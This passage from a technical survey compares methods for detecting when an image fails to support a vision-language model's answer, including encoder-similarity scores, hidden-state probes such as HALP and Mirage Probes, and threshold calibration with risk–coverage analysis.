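The results differ when the score is one input to the full system. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM, the researchers replaced all the features taken from CLIP with SigLIP's cosine. Accuracy was almost the same, at 87.35% against 87.28% for the original, but they kept CLIP because the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 6.8% with SigLIP. Most of that increase seems to come from the choice of classifier, though. When both versions used a random forest, the mirage rate was 6.2% with SigLIP and 6.0% with CLIP, a difference of about 30 records in the 15,004-record test set, which is a weak reason to prefer either encoder.

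DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, gave an AUROC of 0.481. Because it has no text encoder, the researchers used a random projection to compare its vectors with the question, which had little chance of working. The result makes it unlikely that a general property of the pictures explains the detector's success, and it supports the need for training on images and text together. It does not show whether intermediate layers help.

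The researchers measured the difference in average patch similarity between right and unrelated images over the last fifth of the layers. The difference was 0.046 for CLIP, 0.018 for MetaCLIP, which uses the same training objective on different data, and 0.010 for SigLIP. It was close to zero for DINOv2 and for EVA-CLIP, although EVA-CLIP is also trained to match images with texts. The researchers suspect their way of reading intermediate layers doesn't suit EVA-CLIP's architecture.

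They conclude that the late-layer rise depends on CLIP's training objective. But the encoders differ in other ways too, and each spreads its cosines over a different range, so the raw gaps are hard to compare. SigLIP's gap is about a fifth of CLIP's, yet its final cosine is the better detector, so good detection doesn't require a large late-layer gap.

### Comparison with other detectors

Miah and colleagues compared TC-LIA with several alternatives, using a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the methods that need a VLM. The tests on 19,004 records include black images, but the others in the table exclude them.

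| Method | What it uses | Test records | AUROC, overall | AUROC, same-domain images | AUROC, other-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP cosine with pixel check | Separate encoder | 19,004 | 0.908 | 0.790 | 0.938 |
| IAS with pixel check | Separate encoder | 19,004 | 0.880 | 0.740 | 0.905 |
| SigLIP cosine alone | Separate encoder | 14,133 | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.945 |
| IAS alone | Separate encoder | 11,161 | 0.825 | Not listed | Not listed |
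| HALP-style probe, best layer | VLM's hidden states | 11,161 | 0.903 | Not listed | Not listed |
| HALP-style probe, layer 7 | VLM's hidden states | 11,161 | 0.813 | 0.753 | 0.873 |
| CLIP-UP, as replicated | Separate encoder | 11,161 | 0.782 | 0.693 | 0.872 |
| VLM self-classification | VLM's label for the image | 19,004 | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Agreement between two prompts | Two VLM responses | 19,004 | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.646 |
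| Lexical entropy | Variation in wording across answers | 7,500 | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across answers | 7,500 | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Rephrasing consistency | Answers to four paraphrases | 7,500 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.555 |

Black images raise some of the overall scores. When the unsupported records fall into groups of equal size, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs. IAS with the pixel check has AUROCs of 0.740, 0.905 and almost 1 on the three groups, which average 0.88. Without the black images, the average is about 0.82.

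Self-classification has an overall AUROC 0.056 below that of IAS with the pixel check, but it was tested without a pixel check. By the same calculation, adding one would raise its average to about 0.865 and remove most of the gap. It already does slightly better than IAS on same-domain images.

AUROC may also be unfair to a method that returns only a label, because such a method cannot rank cases that share a label. In the main results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified its inputs with 85.1% accuracy and a 7.2% mirage rate, slightly better than TC-LIA alone on both measures. Larger models can be more accurate but may also have higher mirage rates. Claude Opus 4.8 had 87.8% accuracy and an 11.5% mirage rate. TC-LIA's advantage over self-classification is that it runs before the VLM and performs the same whichever VLM follows.

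The strongest competitor to IAS is a probe in the style of HALP, Kogilathota and colleagues' method, which reads the VLM's internal states before it answers. At its best layer, the probe beats IAS by 0.078 on the same records. At layer 7, which the researchers had not tuned, it falls just below IAS. The researchers argue that choosing the layer is part of training the method. That is a fair practical point, but an operator with the labelled data to train a probe can usually set some aside to choose a layer. A harder limit is that the probe needs access to hidden states, which commercial VLMs don't expose.

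Methods that look for variation among answers do little better than guessing, probably because a VLM can invent the same answer repeatedly. In one of Miah and colleagues' examples, InternVL3-38B named the pituitary gland when asked which structure a large mass came from, whether it was given the right scan, an unrelated image or a black one. Agreement among those answers would not show whether the model had used the scan.

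### Why CLIP-UP's score needs caution

CLIP-UP appears in the comparison as a detector that needs only an encoder, but its designers built it to change how a VLM answers. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, give the VLM an extra input that indicates how well the image and question match:

1. A text encoder turns the question into a vector **t**, and an image encoder turns the image into a vector **v**. For multiple-choice questions, the system encodes the question once with each answer option.
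2. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry to produce a correlation vector, **u** = **v** ⊙ **t**. If both vectors have length 1, the entries of **u** add up to their cosine. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), **u** is (0.48, 0.48), and the sum is 0.96. Keeping the separate entries preserves information that the sum would discard.
3. A trained linear layer converts the correlation vector, or several joined together for multiple choice, into a vector of the kind that the language model accepts.
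4. The language model receives this vector along with its usual image and text inputs. Training adjusts only the linear layer, with the correct answer as the target for answerable questions and "I cannot answer" for the rest.

A second version also feeds the correlation vectors into small trainable additions to the language model's layers, leaving its original weights unchanged.

Vardi and colleagues suggest that the extra vector helps because VLMs often take image features from before the encoder's last layer. Those features preserve local detail, but training explicitly aligned only the final whole-image vector with text. This fits the strong performance of the final cosine in the TC-LIA ablation.

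The method works well on multiple-choice questions. On the mismatched-image part of MM-UPD, the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, InternVL3-8B declined none of the unanswerable questions when instructed to choose an option. With the extra vector, it declined 96.6% of them, while its accuracy on the normal versions fell from 88.5% to 84.0%. It handled both the unanswerable and normal versions correctly in 80.9% of pairs. When the model was instead told when to decline, the figure was 76.1%, but that instruction described the kind of flaw in advance, which isn't possible in real use.

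Open-ended questions were much harder, perhaps because they don't give the encoder candidate answers to compare with the image. With the extra vector, InternVL3-8B handled both versions correctly in 38.4% of pairs on RGQA, an open-ended benchmark. A standard fine-tuning method reached 39.8%, and the second version of CLIP-UP reached 42.9%.

An ablation on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, shows how much depends on the training and the encoder. These figures are the percentage of MM-UPD pairs for which the model handled both versions correctly, averaged over the benchmark's three parts:

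| Extra input to the VLM | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| The same learned vector for every question | 45.3% |
| Vector made from the cosine scores | 47.9% |
| Vector made from full correlation vectors | 51.2% |
| As above, but with ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.0% |

A fixed vector with no information about the image or question produced most of the improvement. Vardi and colleagues think it prompts the VLM to use information it already has about the match. The correlation vectors add about six percentage points, but only with a suitable encoder. The researchers used Structure-CLIP, a CLIP variant trained to distinguish sentences with similar wording but different meanings. Its weights were not public, so they recreated it by retraining CLIP on captioned photographs.

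Miah and colleagues list only a pass through CLIP as the input to their replication of CLIP-UP, so they apparently leave out the language model that the extra vector is supposed to influence. They don't explain how they adapted the method or which version of CLIP they used. Their AUROC of 0.782 therefore measures something closer to a classifier on correlation vectors than to CLIP-UP itself.

Vardi and colleagues had already tried such a classifier and found it much weaker than their full method. It accepted only 46.3% of answerable MM-UPD questions in a strict test that required it to accept each question under every rotation of the answer options. With the classifier placed in front of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the system handled both versions of a question correctly in 25.3% of pairs, about half the full method's rate. This is independent evidence that a gate relying only on a separate encoder's features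 can refuse many answerable questions, although the classifier used a different encoder and benchmark from TC-LIA.

The team that designed TC-LIA also tested it, using a benchmark they built, so tests by other groups would carry more weight. Newer work on mirages also examines the answering model. The probes by Ben-Levi and colleagues read its activations, and a comparison by Ahmed and colleagues found that the linear versions were 57% to 75% accurate. Because those probes and TC-LIA predict different labels, their accuracy figures cannot be used to rank them.

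## Training probes on the answering model's own states

The operator of an open VLM can read the model's activations while it processes a request and train a probe on them. Kogilathota and colleagues designed HALP to predict, before the model generates any text, whether its answer will contain a hallucination. HALP's published scores therefore don't measure how well it would detect missing evidence. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, a HALP-style probe trained instead to recognise mismatched images beat IAS at its best layer.

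### How HALP works

HALP passes the image and question through the VLM once and stops where the model would choose its first token. It takes activations from three places in that pass:

1. the vision encoder's output, averaged over all the patch tokens;
2. the decoder's hidden state at the last image token;
3. the decoder's hidden state at the last question token.

HALP reads the two decoder positions at five depths, from the first layer to the last, bringing the total to 11 vectors per request. Each vector has its own probe, a neural network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. In the researchers' tests, a probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds on one graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a full answer.

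The researchers ran eight VLMs on their 10,000 benchmark questions and used GPT-4 to label the answers. GPT-4 flagged only answers that invented objects, contradicted the reference or were completely wrong. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-example sample. But only about one answer in ten contained a hallucination, so if the sample had the same mix, a judge that never flagged anything would have matched the annotators about 90% of the time.

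The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. Only 731 of the 10,000 questions have a reference answer such as "can't tell", so the probes learned mainly about mistakes on questions that can be answered from the image.

The AUROCs for predicting hallucinations were:

| VLM | Encoder output | Last image token, last layer | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, three quarters through | Last question token, last layer |
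|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
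| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Probes work best on the last question token in seven of the eight models. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder alone scores 0.79, and the paper's abstract describes the model as one in which visual features dominate. But a probe on the same model's last question token scores 0.92, so its encoder is unusually good only compared with other models' encoders.

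FastVLM-7B is an exception. Probes on its question token never score above 0.67, and its best score, 0.71, comes from the last image token halfway through the decoder. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that this model combines image and text differently. Reading the wrong position in the sequence could also produce scores like these, so an operator who gets them should check the extraction code first.

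In most models the signal grows stronger with depth, but it often peaks before the last layer. Probes on Molmo and Llama do best halfway through the decoder. The researchers suggest that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose some of the other information. Qwen hallucinated on only about 6% of the questions, so the 2,000 validation examples contain about 115 hallucinations, too few to separate two layers whose AUROCs differ by 0.01.

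The question-token probe's performance also varies by subject. Its AUROC, averaged across models, is 0.86 for recognising attributes such as colour, but only 0.694 for questions about knowledge and identity, such as naming a celebrity or landmark. For questions about video and the order of events it is 0.456, although the VLMs hallucinated on 47% of them. The dataset has only 170 of these questions, so about 34 would be in the validation set. That is too few to show that the probe is worse than guessing, but the result is not evidence that it works on video.

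### How an encoder can predict errors without the question

Probes trained on the encoder's output predict hallucinations better than chance in all eight models, even though that output doesn't depend on the question. One explanation is that VLMs are more likely to make mistakes about some images, such as dark or crowded photographs, whatever the question. A probe that detects such images would still be useful on new images.

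The probe may instead detect which benchmark an image came from. Kogilathota and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by the kind of error they tend to cause. Qwen's hallucination rate ranges from 0.9% for questions about relationships between objects to 9.1% for a mixed group labelled "other". Scoring each question only by its group's hallucination rate would give an AUROC of about 0.64. The encoder can't identify the group directly, but the benchmarks differ in their pictures as well as their questions, so a picture's style can partly indicate the group.

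The probe may also have benefited from images shared between training and validation. The paper describes a split that keeps the same proportion of each hallucination type in both sets, but it doesn't mention grouping by image. HallusionBench, which supplied 617 of the examples, has several questions per image. SourcePulse's *HallusionBench by tianyi-lab* lists 254 questions on 69 images, apparently for a smaller version than the one HALP used. Questions about the same image have the same encoder vector. If the VLM made several mistakes about a training image, the probe could memorise that vector and assign a high risk to the same image in validation.

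The breakdown by question group suggests that image difficulty explains only part of the result. An image-side probe has an average AUROC of 0.57 within attribute questions and 0.56 within relationship questions, barely better than guessing. It reaches 0.73 for object questions and 0.76 for the mixed group, which includes tasks such as arithmetic, reading text and following a video. The table's heading and caption are inconsistent about whether these figures come from the encoder or the last image token, but neither vector contains the question.

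An earlier study suggests the same. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings could identify unanswerable and deceptive questions. The researchers took this as a sign of bias in the datasets.

Splitting the data by image and computing the AUROC separately within each benchmark, which removes the benefit of recognising the source, could show how much of HALP's encoder signal comes from image difficulty. An AUROC still well above 0.5 would be good evidence that some images are harder than others.

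Probes on the question token need a similar check. They already score 0.86 in Qwen, Llama and Phi4 at the first decoder layer, where the model has barely begun to combine image and text, so much of that score may come from the wording of the question. At each model's best layer, the probes score 0.06 to 0.07 higher, which could reflect the image or just a better representation of the question. Kogilathota and colleagues don't compare HALP with a classifier trained on the question text alone, which would help separate the two.

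Even a real difficulty signal from the encoder can't be used to decide whether an image supports an answer to a particular question, because the signal would be the same for every question about that image.

### What Mirage Probes found

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ between mirage-like and non-mirage-like answers when an image is present. To keep a probe from relying on the topic, they built matched pairs. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times without changing its meaning, and the researchers kept groups in which at least one wording led to a mirage-like answer and at least one did not. They took one pair from each group, so both examples had the same image and almost the same question.

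The researchers fed each answer back through the model and recorded the hidden state at every decoder layer, along with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks that update it. Averaging the activations over the words of the answer generally worked best.

They tested four kinds of probe:

- a linear probe on one layer;
- a two-layer neural network on one layer;
- a linear probe on all the layers joined together;
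- a linear probe on the difference between two runs, Δh = h(with image) − h(without image).

The neural network and the joined layers gave no consistent advantage on the matched pairs, which suggests that a single layer holds most of the signal in a simple form. As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the answers. The table gives accuracy after training on matched pairs and reading the hidden state, where guessing would score 50%:

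| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, answer words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, difference probe | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, answer words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
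| Qwen3-32B-VL, difference probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

The linear probe beats the word classifier in every column, though sometimes narrowly. The margin is about one point for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the matched set has only 18 examples. On those same examples, a linear probe on the feed-forward outputs scored 63.3%, below the word classifier's 66.7%. This is an exception to Ben-Levi and colleagues' statement that linear probes beat the word classifier at every location they probed.

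Matching was still worthwhile. When the researchers trained on all their labelled examples instead of matched pairs, the word classifier beat the linear hidden-state probe on every benchmark for both models. A probe trained on unmatched data could appear to detect mirages when it had mostly learned how mirage-like answers are worded.

The difference probe's high accuracy is partly circular, because the mirage-like label depends on how closely the answers with and without the image match. When the two answers are nearly the same, the activations averaged over their words will probably be similar too, so the probe receives much of the information that defined the label. Using it on a new request would require generating both answers in full, and an operator who had both could compare them directly.

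None of these probes is ready to use as a gate, since even the linear probe needs the finished answer.

The researchers also hypothesize that a mirage can arise in two ways. The model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure how much the question helps, they compared the log probability that Ovis gave the correct answer after the real question and after the prompt "What is the answer?" On average, the real question raised the log probability by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. This fits the idea that mirages about radiology images depend less on clues in the text, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and question format.

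### Why HALP and Mirage Probes disagree about the encoder

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or the projector, whereas HALP's encoder probes averaged 0.69. Much of the difference comes from the data, since the two examples in each of Ben-Levi and colleagues' matched pairs share one image and therefore one encoder vector. HALP's encoder probe would also score exactly 0.5 if its test compared only questions about the same image. It does better because its 10,000 examples contain many images from six sources.

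The labels differ too. A blurred image can make a VLM answer wrongly, so encoder features can predict HALP's label. The non-mirage label depends only on how the model responds without the image, so there is little reason to expect encoder features to predict it.

The encoder's output is the same before and after the model answers, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement about it. Timing does matter for the decoder, because a probe that is accurate on finished answers may not detect a mirage before generation.

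Neither label records whether the image supports an answer. The HALP-style probe in Miah and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a support gate because they trained it on matched and mismatched images. However, that test still needs the image controls described above.

### Reading text in damaged images

Neither HALP's main analysis nor the TC-LIA benchmark includes images in which the evidence is cropped, blurred or covered. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with Latent Representation Probing, a method that uses probes to detect errors in reading text, such as mistaking a 50 mph sign for 60 mph.

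All versions of the probe need output tokens. Some average the decoder's hidden states over the words of the answer, and others average the attention from those words to the input. The probes can therefore stop an answer before the user receives it, but they can't avoid the computation needed to generate it.

The best version trains a probe for every layer, picks the five that do best on validation data and takes a majority vote. Yao and colleagues measured abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system either gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. Across four datasets and two VLMs, the vote averaged 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, a VLM fine-tuned to judge answers. The researchers describe the improvement as 7.6%, but the averages in their results table differ by 4.4 percentage points, a relative gain of about 6%.

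The simplest alternative tested samples five answers and measures how well they agree. It needs a threshold but no probe training, and it averaged 0.68. On Gemma3-12B it scored 0.714, close to the vote's 0.727. Agreement may work better here than it did for mirages because a model that can't make out a word may read it differently each time.

To test other causes of uncertainty, the researchers trained probes on HierText, a set of photographs and documents containing text, and tested them on altered versions of it. They covered text with white boxes, added visual noise, changed questions to refer to text that wasn't there, and inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" before the model's answer. Abstention accuracy averaged 0.825, and the voting probes did better on the altered data than on the original in seven of eight comparisons.

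The metric may partly explain that result. If the damage makes nearly every answer wrong, a probe that always abstains will score close to 1. A fair test would also need images with similar damage in places that don't affect the answer, to show whether the probe reacts to missing evidence or to any white box.

On datasets other than the one used for training, the voting probes' average accuracy fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the VLM and the training data. Probes based on attention to the image transferred slightly better, and training on the most varied dataset helped.

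The most useful layers for three of the four datasets were again in the middle of the decoder, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This agrees with HALP's results, although HALP reads the question token and these probes read the answer.

### The first token and words that the image doesn't support

Before HALP, Zhao and colleagues showed that a useful signal exists before the VLM generates its first token. They trained a linear classifier on the scores the VLM gave to every token in its vocabulary as a possible start to the answer (32,000 scores for LLaVA). In a standard decoder, these scores are a fixed transformation of the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, so the method uses much the same information as HALP's last question-token probe.

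One of their tests used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people with spoken questions about them. Some questions are unanswerable because the photograph lacks the necessary detail, so the test measures how well a classifier detects when an image doesn't support an answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with LLaVA under three different prompts, while scores taken from the model's own replies ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Later tokens were less informative, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because the model becomes more confident as it builds on what it has already written.

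The CLIP result limits what this shows. Many VizWiz questions may be unanswerable because the photographs are poor, and a classifier can detect blur without relating the image to the question. The method is now mainly of historical interest, because HALP can also probe earlier layers, where the signal is often stronger.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, investigated whether a VLM's activations show which words in the question have no counterpart in the image. They made 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed, and asked LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about both elements for each image. The model was right 95% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only 48% of the time when it was "no". When the question didn't suggest an answer, as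 in "What is the dog lying on?", the model was right 88.6% of the time.

The researchers then searched the decoder's feed-forward layers for neurons that respond differently to present and absent words. For each neuron, they divided its range of activations into bins and computed

S = 1 − Σₖ √(P(k) Q(k)),

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of present and absent words in bin k. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With two bins, a neuron that is high for 10% of present words and 90% of absent ones has a score of 1 − 2√(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.4.

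Neurons with high scores were most common in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers changed 900 of them, about 0.26% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on the "no" questions from 48.0% to 41.5%, while doubling their activations raised it to 50.5%. Changing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons therefore contribute to the model's answers, but strengthening them corrects few mistakes.

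Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these neurons to flag words for things that are absent from the image. It can check the words of a question before the model answers, which could help with false premises such as "How large is the pneumothorax?" when there is none. But a gate should not refuse every question that contains a flagged word. If a clear X-ray shows no pneumothorax, the word is flagged correctly in "Is there a pneumothorax?", yet the image supports the answer "no". A photograph of a cat also shows no pneumothorax, but it can't be used to answer the question. The classifier would need to be combined with a check that the image is of the right kind.

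### Improving the probes

HALP's training has a weakness because each label comes from a single answer. A model that answers a question wrongly 40% of the time may answer it correctly when the researchers collect the labels, and the probe is then trained to treat the question as safe. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) sampled 10 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the fraction that were wrong. If the true error rate is 40%, that fraction has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 49 for a label from one random answer.

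They also replaced the fixed reading position with a weighted average of the states at all prompt tokens:

h̄ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ).

Here hⱼ is the state at token j, and the probe learns the vector q, which determines how much weight each token receives. This weighting could help in a model such as FastVLM, where the state at the last question token is a poor input for a probe. On short-answer questions, the weighted probes beat simpler linear ones, and training on error fractions usually improved them slightly more. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B.

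These experiments used only text questions, so the gains may not carry over to questions about images. Error fractions are also useful only for predicting mistakes, because a support label doesn't change with the answer the model samples. The experiments do give an idea of how much worse detection is before the answer is generated. On SQuAD, the best method that read the answer had an AUROC about 4% higher on average than the best one that read only the prompt. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, the difference was nearly 7%.

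Other recent work on VLMs probes different parts of the model. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs of individual attention heads and learns to compress them to remove information irrelevant to the label. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) combines several detectors of internal states so that a system can reply "I do not know" when it is uncertain. Both aim to detect hallucinations, so an operator would have to retrain and test them on support labels.

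A probe can also read the model's hidden states when the model is asked a simpler question. The model card for *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)* describes a check on captions that the VLM has already written. For each object in the caption, the system asks the VLM whether the object is visible, and the probe reads the hidden states where the answer would begin. The probe's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks hallucinated objects above real ones, was 0.876, compared with 0.826 for a 122-billion-parameter VLM used as a judge. An operator could run the same check on objects named in a user's question before the model answers, but this use would need to be tested separately, and each object requires another pass through the model.

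### Choosing a probe

An operator building a support gate on an open VLM should start with the hidden state at the last question token, about three quarters of the way through the decoder. The operator should train the probe on labels that record whether each image supports an answer, and compare it with a classifier that receives only the question. Switching to another VLM requires a new probe, because each model has its own hidden states, but the same labels can be reused. Retraining takes only a forward pass over each labelled example and a short training run. Kogilathota and colleagues took about 10 hours on one graphics card to process all 10,000 examples with eight VLMs and train every probe.

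Labels based on a model's errors take more work to maintain, because each new VLM has to answer every training question and someone has to grade its answers. None of the options in the table work with commercial models that expose no internal states. For those models, the remaining options are separate encoders or the VLM's own assessment of its input.

| Method | When it can decide | Access needed | Labels needed | Work needed for a new VLM | Extra cost per request |
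|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALP-style probe for support | Before generation | Decoder hidden states | Whether the image supports an answer | New probe, same labels | One small probe |
| HALP, last question token | Before generation | Decoder hidden states | Whether the model's answer contains a hallucination | New answers, labels and probe | One small probe |
| HALP, encoder output | Before the decoder runs | Vision encoder output | Whether the model's answer contains a hallucination | New answers, labels and probe | One small probe |
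| First-token probe | Before the first token is chosen | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Whether the question is answerable | New probe, same labels | One linear classifier |
| Absent-word detector | Before generation, for words in the question | Feed-forward activations | Which words match the image | New neuron search and classifier, same labels | One linear classifier per word |
| Latent Representation Probing | After the answer, before release | Hidden states or attention weights | How accurate the model's answer is | New answers, labels and probes | A complete answer and up to five probes |
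| Mirage Probes, linear | After the answer | Decoder activations | Comparison of answers with and without the image | New answers, labels and probe | A complete answer and another pass |
| Mirage Probes, difference | After two answers | Decoder activations | Comparison of answers with and without the image | New answers, labels and probe | Two complete answers and two more passes |

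## Setting the threshold and handling withheld questions

The right threshold for a gate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the image doesn't support an answer. Suppose that releasing an unsupported answer incurs a loss of U, refusing a question that the image supports incurs a loss of F, and asking a person to review the case incurs a loss of R. If correct decisions incur no loss and the reviewer is always right, the expected loss is pU for answering, (1 − p)F for refusing and R for a review. The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

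A hospital might set the penalties at 20 for an unsupported answer, 1 for a false refusal and 0.5 for a review. Answering then has a lower expected penalty than a review when the risk p is below 2.5% (20p < 0.5), and refusing does when p is above 50% (1 − p < 0.5). Questions with a risk between these thresholds go to a reviewer.

| Risk that the image doesn't support an answer | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
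|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Answer |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 70% | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Refuse |

Without a reviewer, the system should answer when 20p < 1 − p, or when the risk p is below 1/21 (about 4.8%). Only the ratios between the penalties matter, so the hospital can start by asking how many needless refusals would be as bad as one unsupported answer.

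An operator who keeps a default threshold also accepts its implicit weighting of unsupported answers against false refusals. The full version of TC-LIA answers when its classifier gives the "related" label a probability above 50%, which is right only if an unsupported answer is exactly as bad as a false refusal. If an unsupported answer is 20 times as bad, the probability would have to exceed 95.2%. Thresholds chosen to maximise a general measure also carry an implicit weighting. Effective reliability, one of the measures Yao and colleagues report, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. A system maximises it by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is far too lenient for this hospital.

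### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated. Among many requests with an estimated risk of 2.5%, about 1 in 40 should turn out to be unsupported. IAS is a weighted sum of similarities, so labelled cases are needed to determine what risk a value of 0.107 corresponds to.

A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but an output of 0.1 may not mean a 10% risk of hallucination. The refusal study by Kogilathota and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of refusals that were justified. If a probe's outputs are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. For the seven VLMs whose question-token probes worked well, F1 was between 0.53 and 0.65, so the thresholds should have been around 0.26 to 0.32, but they ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.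 The researchers tested thresholds only in steps of 0.1, and chance may explain some of the spread. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat these outputs as probabilities without checking their calibration.

The probabilities that a VLM assigns to its own words are also unreliable. Yao and colleagues cite several studies that found them badly calibrated, often because the models were overconfident.

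An operator can calibrate any of these scores on local data:

1. Take a random sample of real requests that played no part in training the gate, and have people label whether each image supports an answer.
2. Fit a curve that converts the score s into a risk. A simple choice is log(p/(1 − p)) = a − bs, which has only two numbers to estimate. With more data, the operator can fit a curve of any shape that falls as the score rises.
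3. Group a fresh set of cases by estimated risk and compare each group's estimate with the share that was actually unsupported.

Suppose the fit for IAS gives a = 2 and b = 30, values invented for illustration. A risk of 2.5% then corresponds to an IAS of 0.189, and a risk of 50% to an IAS of 0.067. In the TC-LIA examples, the question about enlarged ventricles scored 0.273 with the right image, so the system would answer it. With an unrelated image it scored 0.165, a risk of 5%, so it would go to review. The question about airspace consolidation would go to review with either image, at risks of 23% and 36%.

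The third step needs many cases because the risk at the important boundary is so low. A group of 100 requests with a true risk of 2.5% has an 8% chance of containing no unsupported pairs. In a group of 1,000, the expected number is 25, give or take about 5. The sample also needs the same share of unsupported pairs as the live system receives, or the fitted risks will be wrong.

One curve may not suit every kind of image. Miah and colleagues fitted separate IAS weights for each of their ten domains. This barely changed the ranking within domains, but AUROC across all domains fell from 0.825 to 0.782. They attribute the drop to scores from different domains no longer sharing a scale. A hospital that adjusts the score for each department would therefore also need to calibrate each department separately.

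### Coverage and risk

A selective predictor is a system that may decline to answer. Researchers describe it by its coverage, the share of requests it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are bad. The idea predates VLMs. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and Whitehead and colleagues applied it to questions about images in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022). Whitehead and colleagues were concerned with incorrect answers, whereas the risk for a support gate is the share of its answers that are unsupported.

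Each threshold gives one pair of values, and together they form a risk–coverage curve. Take the eight pairs from the first section, with supported pairs at 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18 and unsupported pairs at 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Unsupported answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 2 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.16 | 5 | 62.5% | 1 | 20% |
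| 0.05 | 8 | 100% | 4 | 50% |

Risk usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.16 adds a supported pair, so the risk falls. This makes it harder to guarantee a maximum risk. Conformal risk control, a common method for providing such a guarantee, is designed for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the method's standard theorem doesn't apply directly to selective question answering, although other methods based on confidence limits do.

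### Guaranteeing a maximum risk

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use one of these methods to limit false statements by VLMs. It works with any score:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases that it accepts and the bad ones among them.
3. From those two counts, calculate an upper confidence limit on the true risk. Make the limit stricter when the list contains more thresholds, because each one is another chance to pass by luck.
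4. Use the lowest threshold whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, abstain on everything.

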